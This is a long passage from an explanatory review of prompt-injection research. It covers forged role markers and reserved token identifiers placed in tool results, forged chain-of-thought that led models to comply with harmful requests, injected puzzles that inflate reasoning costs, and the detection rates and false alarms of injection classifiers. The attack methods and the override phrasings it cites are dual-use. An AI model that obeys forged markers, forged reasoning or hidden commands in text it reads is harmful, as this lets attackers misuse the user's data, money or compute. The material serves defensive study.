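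To test whether instruction tuning has this effect, the researchers compared three instruction-tuned models with their base versions. Base models don't stop cleanly after a tool call, so they compared the scores each model gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool. The table shows how much more the scores favoured the attacker's tool when the markers had reserved identifiers.

| Model | Base version | After instruction tuning |
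|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

These scores are logits, the values that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to the difference between two logits multiplies the odds of choosing the first option over the second by about 2.7. On Qwen3-8B, the reserved identifiers reduced the odds in favour of the attacker's tool by more than a third before instruction tuning and roughly doubled them after it.

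All three pairs changed in the predicted direction, but the comparison doesn't show why. Instruction tuning changes many things at once, and no experiment varied whether reserved markers appeared only at real boundaries. The scores also don't predict how much the attack depends on the identifiers. Seed-OSS had the smallest score after tuning, yet its success rate fell by almost 59 points without the identifiers. A more direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one of them also on examples with reserved markers inside untrusted text that it should ignore.

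In another experiment, the researchers left every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. With the vector of a different control token, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time on Llama, compared with 98.2% with the original vectors. With the average of the marker's subword vectors, it succeeded only 58.4% of the time. The attack on Llama therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact marker for the start of a message. This may be why changing the forged message's role from system to user made little difference on Llama. On GLM-4.5, the same change reduced the gap from 59.0 to 34.1 points.

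### Smaller gaps on complete tasks

InjecAgent starts after the agent has fetched the hostile text and scores only what the agent does next. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic benchmark in which an agent has to finish whole tasks with simulated email, Slack, travel bookings or a bank account. A program then checks the state of these services to see whether the attack achieved its goal, for example whether money left the account.

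The identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B across 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Zhan and colleagues also tested Llama and Seed-OSS on a smaller set. On banking tasks, attack success against Llama fell from 19.1% in the Matched version to 6.7% in the Split version, a gap of 12.4 points. Against Seed-OSS, it fell from 22.1% to 7.5%.

These gaps look small beside the ones from InjecAgent mainly because the attack rarely succeeded to begin with. On banking, attack success fell by about two thirds for both Llama and Seed-OSS, close to the 59% and 69% reductions on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases. But results varied a lot by task. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 25.5 points on travel bookings but only 5.2 on banking in the smaller set.

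Encoding all tool results without reserved identifiers seems to do little harm to agents' performance. With no attack present, the agents completed 69.0% of tasks with this protection and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, and the test was too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about 14 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that the protection changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, because none of those outputs contained a marker.

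### The tool markers that the usual option leaves out

Turning on `split_special_tokens` gives a model the Split version of a marker only if the tokenizer's files declare that marker special, as they did for all the role markers in the main experiment. To find out how often the option misses a marker, Zhan and colleagues examined 400 of the most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Many of the tokenizers behave identically, so they grouped the models into 67 configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool or reasoning marker as a reserved identifier that an attacker could place in the prompt.

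That is 49% of configurations but 64% of models, because each affected configuration is shared by more models on average. Yang and colleagues' figure of 56.6% covers the 256 models they could test out of 400, while Zhan and colleagues continued down the download rankings until they had 400. Yang and colleagues also included role markers, but counted only markers that the models' templates wrote in sample conversations. The newer count of 33 configurations covers only tool and reasoning markers, whether or not the template wrote them. The 64% better indicates how many popular models have the problem, and the 49% how many separate tokenizer setups need fixing.

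To test how much the missed markers help an attacker, the researchers used only those markers to close the real tool result and open a forged second one. This produced identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tried. Even with its identifiers, the attack succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than the forged system message. On these models, `split_special_tokens` therefore weakens the forged system message but misses the less successful forged tool result. Neither the researchers nor Yang and colleagues tested a forged reasoning block.

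### Why the other study found 7.1 points

In both studies, forged markers with reserved identifiers make the attack on Llama succeed almost every time. The studies' results differ when the same markers arrive as ordinary text.

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the attack | User message | Tool result |
| The model's proper task | Classify a text or answer a question about it | Use tools to carry out a request |
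| Attacker's aim | Make the model print a fixed string | Make the model call the attacker's tool |
| Forged text | Short assistant reply, then a user message with the instruction | System message with the instruction, then a new user message |
| Main models | Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B, Qwen3-8B |
| Success on Llama with identifiers | 100.0% | 98.2% |
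| Success on Llama without identifiers | 99.7% | 39.7% |

The choice of models affects the averages, but the direct-harm figures for Llama in the last column show that it can't be the main explanation for the difference. The extra-token control doesn't explain it either, since Reserved and Split still differ by 58.5 points on Llama when compared directly.

The order of the forged messages also seems to matter little on Llama. In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues forged a short assistant reply followed by a user message with the instruction, much as in the other study. On Llama, the gap between attack success with and without the identifiers was still 54.6 points. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded in about 94% of cases with or without them.

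Yang and colleagues' forged user turns already succeeded 92.8% of the time as ordinary text, so reserved identifiers could add at most 7.2 points, and they added 7.1. On Llama, the text version reached 99.7%, which left only 0.3 points to gain. The attack mostly worked without the identifiers in that setting, so the 7.1-point gain doesn't show that they have little authority.

The forged user turn most likely didn't need its identifiers because it was inside a real user message, and user messages usually rank above tool results, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Without the identifiers, its instruction is still in a message the model normally obeys, whereas the instruction in a forged system message is left in a tool result, which the model has less reason to obey. This explanation is an inference, because neither study tested the same instruction in both a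 user message and a tool result.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They warned the model to treat the user message as data, which gives that message roughly the standing of a tool result. With that warning in place, removing the identifiers cut the success of forged user turns on Llama by 48.3 points, close to the drop that Zhan and colleagues found on the same model.

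The attacker's aim may also contribute. Printing a string is easier than choosing a tool and writing a valid call, and Yang and colleagues counted any reply containing the string as a success, which could include a refusal that quoted it. But this is probably a smaller factor on Llama, where the versions without markers succeeded at fairly similar rates in the two studies (63% and 52%).

If the role-based explanation is right, removing reserved identifiers should hinder an attacker most in tool results and in user messages that the application treats as data. It should hinder an attacker much less in an ordinary chat, where the model is supposed to follow the user's message.

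## Interference with reasoning that uses no tags

A filter that deletes think tags from a message is worthwhile, because many of the tokenizers that Yang and colleagues audited turn typed tags into real ones. But the filter leaves the text between the tags unchanged, and Ye and colleagues found that a sentence from a user or a web page can pass for the model's own reasoning by its style alone.

### How a role probe works

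Ye and colleagues built classifiers, which they call role probes, to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. A model represents each token internally as a hidden state, a long list of numbers. A role probe uses this list to estimate whether the token belongs to system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool text.

The researchers trained the probes on 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web. They wrapped each passage in the tags of each of the five roles in turn, which made 1,250 examples per model. The five versions of a passage contained the same words, so the probe could only distinguish them by their tags. Ordinary conversations were unsuitable because real reasoning has both a reasoning tag and a reasoning style, and a probe could learn to detect either one. The researchers left the tags' own tokens out of the training data, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes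 the model's representation of the words inside it.

The probe itself is simple. It computes a weighted sum of the hidden state for each role and converts the five sums into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token t with hidden state h, the reasoning score is

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h),

where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a model's written reasoning. The user score, or Userness, works the same way.

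### A gardening conversation with the wrong tags

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation in which gpt-oss-20b advised a beginner on growing tomatoes. They tested the conversation with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single pair of user tags. The table shows the average score each kind of text received for its original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
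|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probes had learned only from tags, yet they gave the reasoning almost the same score with or without tags. When the reasoning was inside user tags, its average user score was only 2%.

This was one conversation on one model. In a larger test, the researchers moved the users' messages from 200 conversations into tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command written in a user's voice. On four models, the average user score fell from 84–100% to 76–88%. The tags had some effect, but much less than the style. That test didn't cover reasoning. The broader evidence on reasoning comes from attacks on gpt-oss-20b, where forged reasoning in 313 user messages had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning.

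### The same argument in a different style

Forged reasoning without markers made six OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5) comply with harmful requests about 60% of the time on average. They complied 0 to 4% of the time when the requests were sent alone or with standard attacks. The attack also worked on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2. All nine models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to help models detect this particular attack.

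The researchers then had another model reword each forged passage, keeping its argument but removing the features typical of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The argument seems to have mattered little, since passages that gave plainly irrelevant reasons for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible reasons.

A pattern filter would have trouble using this result because the style isn't confined to one phrase. Changing only the sentence structure reduced success from 61% to 26%, changing five common phrases reduced it to 42%, and changing only the pronouns reduced it to 58%. The paper attributes these figures to gpt-oss-20b, but 61% is also the six-model average, and elsewhere the paper reports a rate above 80% for that model, so it is unclear which models the figures describe.

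The experiment also suggests that rewording untrusted text before the model reads it could be a defence, but Ye and colleagues didn't test rewording as a filter. An attacker who knew about it could look for passages that keep their effect after rewording. Even without such an attacker, 10% is still well above the rate for the bare requests.

### Does the probe score show the cause?

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the probes could predict which attacks would succeed. In 1,000 trials, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarized a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which claimed the command was from the user. When the researchers grouped the trials by the probe's score for how user-like the command was, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70%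 in the highest.

Those trials measured Userness and contained no forged reasoning. The evidence on reasoning comes from a separate set of 626 attempts, which combined the 313 forged passages with their reworded versions. Success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. Rewording lowered both the average score and the success rate, so part of this rise probably repeats the result of the style experiment.

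The agent trials are a better check because the researchers could compare templates that claimed the same role. In a logistic regression that accounted for the claimed role, the coefficient for Userness, scored from 0 to 1, was 6.01. A score 10 percentage points higher was associated with about e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times the odds of success. The probe evidently measures something beyond the label an attacker chooses.

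It is harder to show that the perceived role causes the model to obey. The researchers controlled the wording, so the experiments are good evidence that wording affects success. But a template could make a command look more like a user's and, separately, more like a task the agent still has to do. A more direct test would be to keep the text the same, shift the model's hidden state towards or away from a role, and see whether its behaviour changed.

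The probe's five probabilities must also add up to 1, so if a passage's style raises its reasoning score, its user score has to fall, even if the model still represents the user tag elsewhere in the hidden state. Ye and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. Their results show that style strongly affects the features the probe uses, but the model may still represent where the text came from.

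Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted a role probe to measure how closely untrusted text resembled a system message, and tested it on two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts and reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt (0.5 if guessing).

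| Attacks compared with harmless prompts | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|
| All attacks | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Successful attacks | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Unsuccessful attacks | 0.631 | 0.757 |

The higher values for successful attacks fit Ye and colleagues' theory, but this is only a correlation. Gupta and Tembey note that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain them, and they call for experiments that intervene directly. Position is another possible explanation. Ye and colleagues found that on gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored untagged text near the start of a prompt as almost entirely system text, but gave only 5% to a correctly tagged system message that began 100 tokens into the prompt.

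Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention moves away from the original instruction rather than measuring roles, did better on the successful attacks, reaching 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. The role score may therefore be one of several internal signs that an attack is working. The role probe's overall AUROC of 0.707 means that a harmless prompt would outscore an attack in about three comparisons out of ten, so this version of the probe would make a poor filter on its own. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of a hosted service usually don't have.

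### When real markers still matter

Removing the reserved identifiers from forged markers greatly weakened the attacks on three of the four model families that Zhan and colleagues tested. If style simply overrode tags, this should have made little difference. Ye and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect, because they added or removed whole tags and never compared two encodings of the same tag.

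The two studies also used mostly different models. Both tested Qwen3 models and found that the text has a strong effect on them. Qwen3-8B was the model that hardly needed the identifiers, and in a larger Qwen3 model, Ye and colleagues found that users' messages still looked 76% user-like inside tool tags.

Results from the GLM family suggest that a model can rely heavily on real markers to recognize a new message and also accept unmarked text as its own reasoning. Forged system messages mostly failed on GLM-4.5 without the identifiers, while forged reasoning with no markers succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6. These were different attacks on different versions, so the results aren't directly comparable.

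An operator therefore has good reason to remove forged identifiers, but shouldn't expect that to protect the model's reasoning. Like the two tokenizer studies, Ye and colleagues didn't test forged reasoning with real reasoning tags. However, if a model already follows untagged forged reasoning nine times out of ten, adding the tags could raise that rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

### Problems that make a model think longer

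Text can also disrupt a model's reasoning without imitating it. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed difficult but irrelevant problems in web text that a model would read to answer a question. The model often worked through these problems before answering the question correctly. The user might notice only a delay, but the company running the application paid for the extra reasoning.

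In one test, OpenAI's o1 answered 100 questions about short Wikipedia passages. The attack raised its average reasoning from 162 to 7,435 tokens per question, while its accuracy stayed at 100%. At the paper's listed price of $60 per million output tokens, the average cost of reasoning rose from about 1 cent to about 45 cents per question.

Newer models didn't resist the attack better. On questions with longer articles, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used about 2,200 and GPT-5 about 3,600. The attack also made coding agents reason for longer, at worst 12.7 times the usual length in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3 times in Codex and 2.8 times in Claude Code. The programs they wrote still passed all the tests, so checking the finished work wouldn't have revealed the problem.

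Kumar and colleagues suspect that reasoning models are trained to solve problems they come across, even those unrelated to the user's question. If so, the model need not mistake the problem for its own reasoning, and a filter for reasoning style could easily miss the attack. Three commercial or open guardrails, from Lakera, General Analysis and Meta, failed to flag it. A maths puzzle contains no dangerous request, and out of context it looks like something a student might ask.

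### What filtering and paraphrasing cost

Kumar and colleagues tested two defences that change the retrieved text before the reasoning model reads it. In the first, GPT-4o keeps only the information relevant to the user's question, and in the second, it paraphrases the whole text. They tested both against a generic problem that an attacker could add to any page and a tailored problem written to fit the page and the question.

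The first version of the paper tested the defences with o1 on FreshQA, a set of factual questions. A later version used MuSR, which contains stories such as murder mysteries that take several steps of reasoning to solve. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens in each test and the accuracy on MuSR. Accuracy on FreshQA was 100% throughout.

| Defence | Injected problem | Tokens, FreshQA | Tokens, MuSR | Accuracy, MuSR |
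|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 751 | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 7,313 | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 576 | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 589 | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 7,462 | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 563 | 820 | 40% |

On FreshQA, filtering stopped both attacks and did not appear to reduce accuracy. But the filter had cut the text from thousands of tokens to about 200, and Kumar and colleagues point out that o1 may have been able to answer without it. The murder mysteries in MuSR are a harder test, because the model needs the story to identify the culprit and a filter may delete a clue that seems irrelevant. Filtering halved accuracy on MuSR when the attack's problem was tailored to the story. With the generic problem, accuracy fell to zero and the reasoning stayed long, as if the filter had kept the problem and removed the story.

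Paraphrasing gave nearly opposite results in the two tests. It did nothing against the generic problem on FreshQA. On MuSR it stopped the generic problem, but the tailored one still made the reasoning about 50% longer than normal. The difference could be due to the kind of text, the exact wording of the problems or chance. The FreshQA comparison seems to have used only five questions.

The MuSR figures also call for caution, because it is hard to see why an irrelevant problem would raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, and because the paper's text gives 40% for filtering with a tailored problem while its table gives 30%. The paper's first version recommended that developers always use simple defences of this kind, but the later version calls them largely ineffective. Filtering still seems reasonable for an application that looks up single facts, but risky for one that must reason about a whole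 contract or medical record. Either defence also adds the price and delay of a second model call to every request, including harmless ones.

A system can limit the amount of reasoning without a filter that recognizes the injected problem. A low effort setting isn't enough, since o1 on that setting still went from 345 reasoning tokens to 4,940. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating a budget from the user's question alone, so that a hostile page can't increase it. But a short question such as "Is this contract valid?" may need a lot of reasoning if the document is complicated, so a budget based only on the question could cut the model off too early.

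### What a filter for reasoning style would wrongly catch

A filter for forged reasoning would have to detect the style of reasoning, which harmless text often shares. For example, the gardening conversation, with everything inside user tags, closely resembles what a model receives when someone pastes in an old chat and asks about it. The probe scored the reasoning in the gardening conversation at 85%, above the 79% average for forged reasoning in the attacks, so a threshold low enough to catch the average forgery would also have flagged it.

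Developers paste transcripts of a model's reasoning when they want to know why it made a mistake, and some applications pass one model's reasoning to another for review. People also write this way, as in a support worker's note that might read, "The user wants a refund. Need to check the order date first." A filter that blocked the note would stop an assistant from helping with an ordinary refund, and one that reworded a developer's transcript could remove the sentence that explained the mistake.

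Ye and colleagues warn of a further problem if developers train the model itself to discount reasoning-like text. If the model can't distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation, it has to discount both. It would then recheck its own conclusions and might not act on them, which would make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. It applies less to a separate input filter, because the application can mark which text the model wrote and have the filter inspect only the rest.

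Neither Ye and colleagues nor Gupta and Tembey report a false positive rate for pasted transcripts. A useful test would include debugging requests, support notes and reasoning passed between models, and would measure user messages and tool results separately. A recipe page is unlikely to contain notes about what "the user" wants, so a filter could be stricter there than with a developer's message. Stricter filtering of tool results would still cause problems for a coding agent that opens a log of its own earlier work, because the log is a tool result and may be full of genuine reasoning.

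## Classifiers trained to detect injected instructions

A trained detector learns from examples what attacks look like, so its developers don't have to list the phrases it should catch. It can recognize paraphrases that a pattern filter would miss, but it can also learn to flag harmless text about security.

### From labelled prompts to a score

To build a detector, developers collect prompts, label each one as an attack or harmless, and fit a model that predicts the label. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, compared seven detectors, and the simplest of them shows how this works. It counts words and pairs of words, giving more importance to those that occur in few prompts (a method called TF-IDF). It multiplies each of these values, x, by a weight, w, that it learned in training. It then adds the results to a constant, b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

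score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Words that are common in the training attacks get high weights, such as 5.9 for "tool", 5.2 for "disregard" and 5.1 for "system". The filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Shire and Kim set the threshold at 0.518, which gave the best results on a separate set of labelled prompts. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.850, so the filter would have blocked it even though the developer was trying to prevent attacks.

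Other detectors are small language models, such as DistilBERT and DeBERTa, that developers train further on labelled prompts. They use word order and context, and also return a score. A lower score threshold for blocking catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

A developer can instead ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. This requires no labelled examples, and the developer can describe the user's task and explain what counts as an attack. The model can also give reasons for its answer. But it is slower and more expensive than a small classifier, and an injection in the text might also influence the model doing the check.

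### Amazon Bedrock's prompt-attack filter

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a filter for attacks on models that run on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three kinds of attack the filter looks for. Jailbreaks try to get around a model's safety training. Prompt injections try to override the developer's instructions, as when a user tells a banking assistant that it is now a chef. Prompt leakage attacks try to make the model reveal its system prompt, and only the filter's Standard tier covers them.

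The wording of a prompt may not show whether it is an attack. A developer might tell the model that it is a banking assistant, and a user might tell it that it is a chemistry expert. The two sentences have the same form, but only the user's is an attack. Developers therefore put special tags around the user's text, and the filter checks only the tagged text. This avoids a problem with OpenRouter's default settings, where a warning in the system prompt can trigger the filter.

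Developers can easily forget the tags. With two of Bedrock's functions for calling a model, the filter doesn't check any text for prompt attacks if the tags are missing, so a developer might believe the filter is working when it isn't. The tags should be hard to guess, because a user who guessed the closing tag might be able to place text outside the part the filter checks.

Developers set the filter's strength to none, low, medium or high. They also choose whether the filter replaces a detected attack with a prepared message or only reports it. AWS doesn't explain in this guide how the detector works, or give a detection rate or false positive rate for each strength. Customers would have to measure both rates on their own traffic.

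### How PIDS-Bench tests a detector

Shire and Kim collected 35,000 labelled prompts, just over half of them attacks. About half of the attacks came from three public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini generated the rest as variations on known attacks. Most of the harmless prompts came from four public collections, and GPT-4o-mini reworded them. The researchers used 27,093 prompts for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for the main test. They kept all versions of a prompt in the same group, so a detector couldn't do well by remembering a close copy.

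They also made five more difficult test sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts, of which 872 came from public collections and 600 were written for the benchmark;
- 405 attacks disguised with look-alike letters, digits in place of letters, or zero-width characters;
- 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks;
- 1,998 reformatted prompts, half of them attacks, which the researchers had wrapped in JSON (a common format for structured data), surrounded with extra text, or given an opening that resembled a system prompt;
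- 2,297 prompts for comparing six types of attack.

Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors on their own data. Two more, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI, are ready-made injection detectors, and the last two, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, are broader safety filters. The table shows results at each detector's default setting, which is a threshold of 0.5 for those that return a score. F1 combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

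| Detector | F1, main test | Disguised attacks caught | Public harmless prompts flagged | Benchmark's own harmless prompts flagged | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 96.5% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 98.8% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 98.7% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 90.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
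| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97.0% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 32.4% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 48.4% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

The first three detectors had an advantage on the main test because they were trained on similar prompts. Their training data also included the same kinds of disguise, so their high scores on disguised attacks don't show that they would detect a new kind.

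The detectors had different weaknesses when the subject matter changed. DistilBERT caught 99% or more of the attacks about medicine, law and finance but only 43.5% of those about programming. TF-IDF caught 91.6% of the programming attacks but flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts. Testing either detector on general chat wouldn't have revealed these weaknesses.

Reformatting matters for agents because tool results often arrive as JSON. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9% of harmless prompts wrapped in JSON and 91.8% of those that opened like a system prompt. These prompts came from the set about security and related subjects, so the detector may not flag ordinary JSON content, such as weather reports, at the same rate.

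### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

DeBERTa-v3 had the best F1 score and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test, but it flagged almost a third of the public prompts about security and related subjects. The higher rate doesn't apply to all traffic, but it would be a serious problem for an assistant that answers questions from security staff or developers.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem of false positives. On the full set of 1,472 harmless prompts, one DeBERTa-v3 model gave 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less, so most of its false alarms had high scores rather than borderline ones. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range for the three detectors they had trained. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for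 TF-IDF and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

The ready-made ProtectAI detector flagged only 8.3% of the same public prompts, but it missed about 14% of the attacks in the main test. A detector can therefore have a low false positive rate on these prompts, at least if it misses more attacks.

The researchers then tried to correct the false alarms by retraining the two neural detectors with 419 additional harmless prompts. These prompts contained security language and were written in much the same style as the benchmark's own harmless prompts.

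| Detector | Test prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written for the benchmark | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on prompts like the added ones but made little difference on the public prompts. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts could be due to chance, since the size of the improvement varied a lot between the five training runs. Adding 100, 200 or 300 examples gave similar results to adding 419, so adding more of the same kind probably wouldn't help. A company that wrote its extra training examples and its test prompts in the same style could easily but mistakenly believe it had solved the problem.

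Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless prompts from public chats, the obvious next step. Their results show that these curated examples don't transfer well, but do not rule out that other extra harmless examples could.

This is partly because people often phrase harmless requests as commands. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that asked the model to play a role, imagine a situation or run something, compared with 24.7% of the others. Role-play attacks make up 15% of the attacks in the benchmark's main collection, so the detector may have learned to associate such phrases with attacks.

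The source still mattered after the researchers accounted for this structure. GPT-4o-mini had reworded the harmless training prompts, while at least some of the public test prompts were in users' own words. The detectors may therefore have learned to associate tidy phrasing with harmless text, though the study didn't test this explanation.

### NotInject and trigger words

NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks, such as "ignore" and "system". Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu created it to find detectors that react to single words instead of the prompt's meaning.

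Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used NotInject to test LLaDA-Guard, a safety filter that reads text in an unusual way. Most filters based on language models read a prompt and predict one word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the prompt's tokens and measures how well it can predict them if it assumes that the prompt is unsafe, then repeats this on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

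s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe),

and the filter flags the prompt if s is above zero. Tokens throughout the prompt contribute to the score, which should make a single suspicious word less important.

LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the NotInject prompts, regardless of how many trigger words they contained. Three other safety filters, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite, flagged more prompts as the number of trigger words rose. But all four filters look for harmful content in general, so the result doesn't show how well LLaDA-Guard would catch an injection that asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email.

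A filter with a perfect result on NotInject can still raise false alarms on other prompts. Lek and colleagues tested the filters on PHTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard flagged about 12% of them, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3 and 23% for WildGuard.

### Why a 1% false positive rate can be too high

When one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts raises mostly false alarms. A company that receives 100,000 prompts a day would get 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% would be real. If a reviewer spent a minute on each alarm, checking one day's alarms would take about 18 hours.

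In general, if a share a of prompts are attacks, and the detector has detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = da / (da + f(1 − a)).

To make half the alarms real in this example, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or one false alarm in every 1,100 harmless prompts. Increasing the detection rate to 100% instead would make only about 9% of alarms real.

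Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their neural detectors, each at the threshold that had worked best on the separate set of labelled prompts. If one prompt in ten were an attack, 89.3% of DeBERTa-v3's alarms would be real. At one in a thousand, the share would fall to 7.0%, and DistilBERT's would fall to 3.8%. These figures use the detectors' low false positive rates on ordinary prompts, so an even smaller share of alarms would be real at a company whose users often discuss security.

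### Detection at fixed false positive rates

Because false alarms are so disruptive, it helps to measure how many attacks a detector catches when its false-alarm rate is capped. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) did this in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, with caps of 1%, 5% and 10%. They trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three sets from other sources. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that runs the same ProtectAI classifier as in PIDS-Bench.

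The table shows detection rates for three of the detectors, averaged over three versions of the training data.

| Test set | Harmless prompts | DeBERTa, 1% limit | DeBERTa, 5% limit | TF-IDF, 5% limit | LLM Guard, 5% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same sources as training | 40 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 62.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 33.7% | 52.2% | 27.8% | 20.6% |
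| Injections and NotInject | 339 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| Injections and harmless prompts from Qualifire | 1,993 | 9.8% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 33.3% |

At the 5% limit, DeBERTa caught almost all attacks from familiar sources but fewer than a third of those in Qualifire, a public dataset for injection detectors. LLM Guard did best of the detectors on Qualifire and worst on the other sets. In the NotInject test, it caught only one of the 339 attacks, because about 17 harmless prompts scored at least as high as the other 338 attacks. The best detector therefore depends on the traffic, as Akinrele and Gowda conclude.

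The researchers also gave the TF-IDF detector a few yes-or-no signals, such as whether a prompt mentioned the system prompt or told the model to disregard rules. In the NotInject test, these signals cut its detection rate at the 5% limit from 54.5% to 4.7%, probably because they made the detector more confident about the words that NotInject uses in harmless prompts.

Another addition was a rule-based score that records the reasons for an alarm. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, and a request to encode the answer adds 2.8. If both appear, the prompt gets another 2 points, for a total of 8.4. Combining this score with RoBERTa, another small language model, raised detection of the harmful requests at the 1% limit from 43.6% to 45.6%. The gain is small, but reviewers can see which rules a prompt matched, which helps them decide whether an alarm is real.

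The detection rates in the table are a rough guide. These detectors were trained on 694 prompts, far fewer than the detectors in PIDS-Bench, and much of that material was requests for harmful content rather than injections. A 1% limit on false alarms allows none among 40 harmless prompts, so a single unusual prompt could change the result. On the other hand, the rates may be higher than a company would get in practice, because the researchers used the test results to set the threshold for each limit, whereas a company has to choose a threshold before it knows which prompts are attacks.

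### Long documents and AgentWatcher

A short injection in a long report is harder to find than the same words in a chat message. Small classifiers can also process only a limited amount of text at once. Shire and Kim, for example, trained DeBERTa-v3 on at most 512 tokens. An application can split a document into pieces and check each one, but this gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If the false positive rate is 1% per piece and the errors are independent, a harmless document split into 20 pieces has an 18% chance of triggering the filter.

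Lek and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding harmless filler to prompts and changing the position of the harmful passage. Several filters did much worse when the passage came early in a longer prompt, but LLaDA-Guard was much less affected.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose AgentWatcher, a monitor that reads only the parts of a long context that seem to have influenced the agent's next action. Suppose an agent paying an electricity bill has read a text that contains an instruction to send money to someone else. AgentWatcher checks the agent's next action in three steps.

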